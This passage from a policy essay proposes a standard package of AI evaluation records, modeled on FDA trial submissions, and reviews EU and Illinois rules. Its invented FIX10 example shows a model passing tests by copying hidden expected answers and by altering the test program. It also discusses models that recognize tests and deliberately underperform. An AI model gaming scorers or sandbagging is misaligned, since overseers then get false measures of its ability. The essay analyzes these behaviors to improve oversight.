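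The records could not show how the behavior had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigating such incidents thoroughly would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, METR had the interviews and most of the transcripts.

### When readers can't repeat the reanalysis

Later in the year, Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and to interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions made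 METR's work harder for others to check.

Anthropic said it withheld details of what caused the speedup because they are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. That may well justify keeping them from the public, but Anthropic could still show the same data to a second group of reviewers, who could then check METR's estimate.

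## What a standard AI evaluation submission would contain

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR received most of its transcripts only after it pointed out the limits of OpenAI's first batch. FDA and drug sponsors rarely have to negotiate like this, because FDA specifies in advance which datasets and documents belong in an application. No regulator has done the same for AI evaluations, so the package described here is a proposal adapted from the clinical model.

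| Part | Contents | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run register | A row for every run, including aborted ones | See how many results the developer had to choose from |
| Settings | Exact model version, prompts, tools, limits, code revision | Repeat the run, or judge whether two runs are comparable |
| Transcripts | Every message, tool call and output, unedited, with the final files the scorer tested | Check what happened in an attempt |
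| Scored dataset | A row for each attempt, with its score and exclusion flags | Recompute the result under another rule |
| Description file | The meaning, origin and permitted values of each column, and each scorer's rule, in machine-readable form | Understand a score without reading the code |
| Scoring code | The programs and judge prompts that produced the scores and the reported result | Find choices that the description leaves out |
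| Guide to known defects | Faulty tasks, crashes, missing records and suspected leaks, in prose | Decide what to check first |

An Inspect log already holds much of this, though the proposal keeps the scores and the transcripts in separate files. Transcripts take up a lot of space, but UK AISI reports that storing repeated messages once and compressing the files better has made typical logs of tool-using models about ten times smaller.

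The register is the main addition. The developer enters each run before it starts, with its purpose and the rule for scoring it, so the register also does part of the work of a trial protocol. Suppose a developer tests a model on FIX10, an invented evaluation like FIX4 but with ten faulty programs and one attempt at each. The register contains three runs:

| RUNID | Entered | Purpose | Planned rule for exploits | Attempts completed | Status |
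|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 Aug | Final test | Count as failures | 3 of 10 | Sandbox failed |
| R2 | 3 Aug | Retry of R1 | Count as failures | 10 of 10 | Success |
| R3 | 10 Aug | Final test, new prompt | Count as failures | 6 of 10 | Stopped by staff |

The developer reports R2. A tester with only R2's log would not know that the developer had also tried another prompt and stopped after six attempts. With the register, the tester can ask whether staff stopped R3 because it was going badly.

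Inspect could supply most of these rows. It writes a log even when a run crashes or someone interrupts it, and a retry creates a new log instead of overwriting the old one. But a retry can reuse attempts that the first run completed, so R1's three finished attempts also appear in R2's log. A program that added up the attempts in both logs would count 13 instead of 10. Each attempt therefore needs an identifier that stays the same wherever it appears, like a patient's USUBJID.

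### Ten attempts and three success rates

In R2, the scorer passed six of the ten repairs. A reviewer then read all ten transcripts and found that two of the six had exploited the scorer. In attempt 2, the model found the hidden tests and wrote code that returned the expected answers without repairing the fault. In attempt 7, it changed the test program so that it always reported success. The scored dataset looks like this:

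| ATTEMPT | SCORE | EXPLFL | EXPLRSN | EVIDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-01 | 1 | N | | |
| R2-02 | 1 | Y | Copied expected answers from hidden tests | Message 23 |
| R2-03 | 0 | N | | |
| R2-04 | 1 | N | | |
| R2-05 | 1 | N | | |
| R2-06 | 0 | N | | |
| R2-07 | 1 | Y | Altered the test program | Message 41 |
| R2-08 | 0 | N | | |
| R2-09 | 1 | N | | |
| R2-10 | 0 | N | | |

SCORE is the scorer's original verdict, which the reviewer leaves alone. EXPLFL marks the exploits, EXPLRSN gives the reason, and EVIDENCE points to the place in the transcript. With one row for each attempt, a tester needs only SCORE and EXPLFL to compute three success rates:

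| Treatment of the exploits | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As scored | All passes ÷ all attempts = 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Count as failures | Passes with EXPLFL = N ÷ all attempts = 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Drop | Passes with EXPLFL = N ÷ attempts with EXPLFL = N = 4 ÷ 8 | 50% |

The same choice moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270.

The three rates measure different things. A company that wants its programs repaired would care most about the 40 percent, because an exploit leaves the fault in place. The 50 percent is a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds without cheating only if the two dropped tasks were no harder than the others. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, 50 percent is too high. The 60 percent measures how often the model passed the scorer, whether or not it cheated. According to the register, the developer planned to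 count exploits as failures, so if it advertises 60 percent, it should explain why it departed from that plan.

The flag also needs an exact definition. Suppose the model tried to alter the test program in attempt 8 as well, but failed. If EXPLFL covers only exploits that produced a pass, attempt 8 stays in the data and the third rate is 50 percent. If the flag covers every attempted exploit, attempt 8 drops out too and the rate becomes 4 ÷ 7, or 57 percent. The description file settles the question:

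```json
{
  "name": "EXPLFL",
  "label": "Passed by exploiting the scorer",
  "values": {
    "Y": "Yes",
    "N": "No",
    "U": "Nobody reviewed the transcript"
  },
  "origin": "Human reviewer, from the transcript",
  "rule": "Y only if the attempt passed because of the exploit. Failed exploits are N."
}
```

In larger evaluations, staff may read only the transcripts that a program has flagged as suspicious. Without the value "U" to mark the unread ones, a tester would mistake thousands of them for honest transcripts.

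### Leaving out a bad run

Developers write their own logs, so a dishonest one could inflate its reported success rate by leaving weak runs out of the register. If each run consists of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent will succeed on six or more in about one run out of six. A developer that makes ten runs and reports only the best has an 84 percent chance of reporting a success rate of 60 percent or higher.

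AI developers need a substitute for the charts that hospitals keep. They could send each register entry to an outside body before the run starts and a hash of the log when it ends. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The outside body could then detect later edits without holding the transcripts.

Hashes can't reveal a run that the developer never registered, so someone also has to check the company's other records, as FDA inspects trial sites. Each Inspect log includes the number of tokens the model read and wrote. An auditor could add these up and compare the total with the company's computing records. If the registered runs used 2 billion tokens in August and the evaluation team used 20 billion, the auditor should ask what the other 18 billion were for. A developer could still disguise an evaluation as development work, but it would have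 to falsify several records.

### When nobody can repeat the run

A developer may change or withdraw a model before an outsider can test it. FDA's reviewers reanalyze a trial without repeating it, and a tester likewise wouldn't have to run the model again. If somebody kept the files, the tester could compute the three rates for FIX10 even years after the model was withdrawn.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, already has a retention rule that partly covers this. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The rule doesn't mention complete transcripts, which the proposed package would add.

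The files are useful only if the tester knows which model produced them. A developer could record a hash of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to identify the version without revealing the weights themselves. Results from before an update describe only the earlier version. Under the Code, signatories revise their risk reports when a model changes materially, and they generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

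Even an unchanged model gives different outputs between runs. If its true success rate on FIX10 is 60 percent, a new run will produce exactly six passes only about a quarter of the time, and four or fewer about a sixth of the time. A rerun with four passes is therefore weak evidence against the developer. Recomputing R2's result from its own rows should always give six, and any other answer means the data or the code contains an error, unless the scorer is itself an AI model. Such a scorer may judge the same answer differently the second time, so the package needs its original output as well as its prompt and version.

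### Dangerous content and missing reasoning

A transcript from a test of hacking skills may contain a working attack, and almost any transcript may reveal how the developer built its scaffold. The Code's rules for such material are similar to FDA's rules for patient data. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their risk reports without redactions, except those required by national security law, and where necessary publish a summary that omits sensitive material.

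A developer could publish FIX10's scored dataset, rewording the reasons for exclusion if necessary, and show the transcripts only to regulators and approved testers. Anyone could then compute the three rates, but the public would have to trust those testers on whether attempts 2 and 7 were exploits.

Developers may also withhold a model's chain of thought, even from testers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, writes in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that adequate access for outside evaluators under the Code can include chains of thought and the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.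 They also report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

The package can at least include a column showing whether the reasoning for each attempt is complete, summarized or withheld, much as sponsors mark a box "NOT SUBMITTED" on the annotated case report form. In attempt 7, the tool calls show that the model altered the test program, so the tester can flag it without seeing the reasoning. Without the reasoning, though, the tester may be unable to tell a deliberate exploit from a clumsy edit, and will probably miss some exploits that leave less obvious traces.

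### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse. The Code's definition of deception includes deliberately doing worse. No scored dataset can solve this problem, because the conclusion about ordinary use may be wrong even if every row is accurate.

Testers can search the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation," flag those attempts and compare their success rate with that of the others. A difference would be worth investigating, although the flagged tasks may also have been easier or harder. Similar rates would prove little, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

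The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use, and the guide to known defects is a natural place for this. Drug trials can differ from ordinary use too, as Relenza's did, but a patient's body doesn't react in this way to being tested. The objection is correct, so the package supports firm conclusions only about what the model did during the test.

### Choosing the wrong fields

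AI evaluations are changing quickly, so a format that regulators fix now might require details that soon stop mattering and omit others that turn out to be essential. Regulators would have many possible details to choose from, since Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 papers they reviewed. They designed Evaluation Cards as a "permissive reporting standard," in which a partly completed card is still useful. They also note that forms evaluators have to fill in by hand have not been widely adopted.

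Making the exclusion flag optional is sensible for a public catalog, which depends on contributors' goodwill. It works less well for a submission to a regulator, because the developers whose results depend on exclusions have the most reason to leave the flag blank.

A first version could require only identifiers for the run and attempt, the model version, the run's status, the original score, and any exclusion with its reason. Developers could name and arrange everything else as they liked, provided they described it. CDISC's founders started with the same compromise, which made it harder to pool data, and it would do the same here.

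The law should also let the regulator choose the format, as section 745A(a) does for FDA, so that the format can change without new legislation. Even then, some early choices will probably last much longer than anyone intended, as XPORT has.

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

None of the main legal and voluntary routes sets a data format for evaluation records. The European Commission has the broadest legal powers and could enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models from 2 August 2026. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code.

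*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. Where confidentiality requires it, the Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluation. The Commission or its experts would then have to keep the only full record of those tests, and the developer could not omit a run.

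When a company responds to the Commission's preliminary findings in a case that could end in a fine, the regulation requires A4 pages, type of at least 12 points, and a maximum of 50 pages. It sets no such requirements for transcripts or scores. The Commission may issue technical specifications for sending information, and it treats a file as not received if it is "inoperable or unusable." That rule is a little like FDA's rejection on arrival, but without a list of required datasets it will catch only broken files.

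The Code's reporting measures cover more of what a tester needs. Signatories report all results relevant to the risks they are assessing, explain how they scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For FIX10, a random sample of five attempts has a 22 percent chance of containing neither exploit, and even a sample with both would not give the success rates for all ten attempts. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The measures don't specify a file format.

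The Code's glossary comes closer to the proposed package. It suggests developers can show that an evaluation is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough of their data and code, along with details of the methods and test environment. The AI Office could publish a template for this without a new law.

In August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, covering safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It may find reviewing the answers harder than getting them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited. A common format would save these few people some work, but Europe's drug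 regulators found that it can't replace them.

### Illinois and other states

Of these laws, only the Illinois one has a format requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims." The quotation comes from the text the Senate passed, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendments. But the requirement applies to summaries, and the Act doesn't name a format. A data file containing only "FIX10: 60%" would be machine-readable, but nobody could compute the other two rates from it.

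The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026. Its requirement for annual independent audits goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

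An auditor will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor could still recompute FIX10's rates there if the developer had the files ready. But the audit tests whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, so the auditor may never need to recompute a score.

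The Act could nevertheless give a voluntary data standard some legal force. Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes how it incorporates national and international standards. If a developer fails to comply with its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that wrote the proposed package into its framework would therefore have to follow it.

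California's is the only one of the three state laws in force. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not the data behind them. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. If so, one state could influence evaluation records across the country by specifying a format for them.

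### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see runs start and check that each one appears in the register, which would guard against omitted runs better than any file the developer sends afterwards.

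The reported pledges concern access to the companies, not the format of their records. The two companies could add a format to their agreements with evaluators now. If both used the same columns, an evaluator who had worked at Anthropic could check OpenAI's results without first learning a new layout. But either company could later withdraw its pledge or withhold a particular run without breaking the kind of legal duty that binds drug sponsors.
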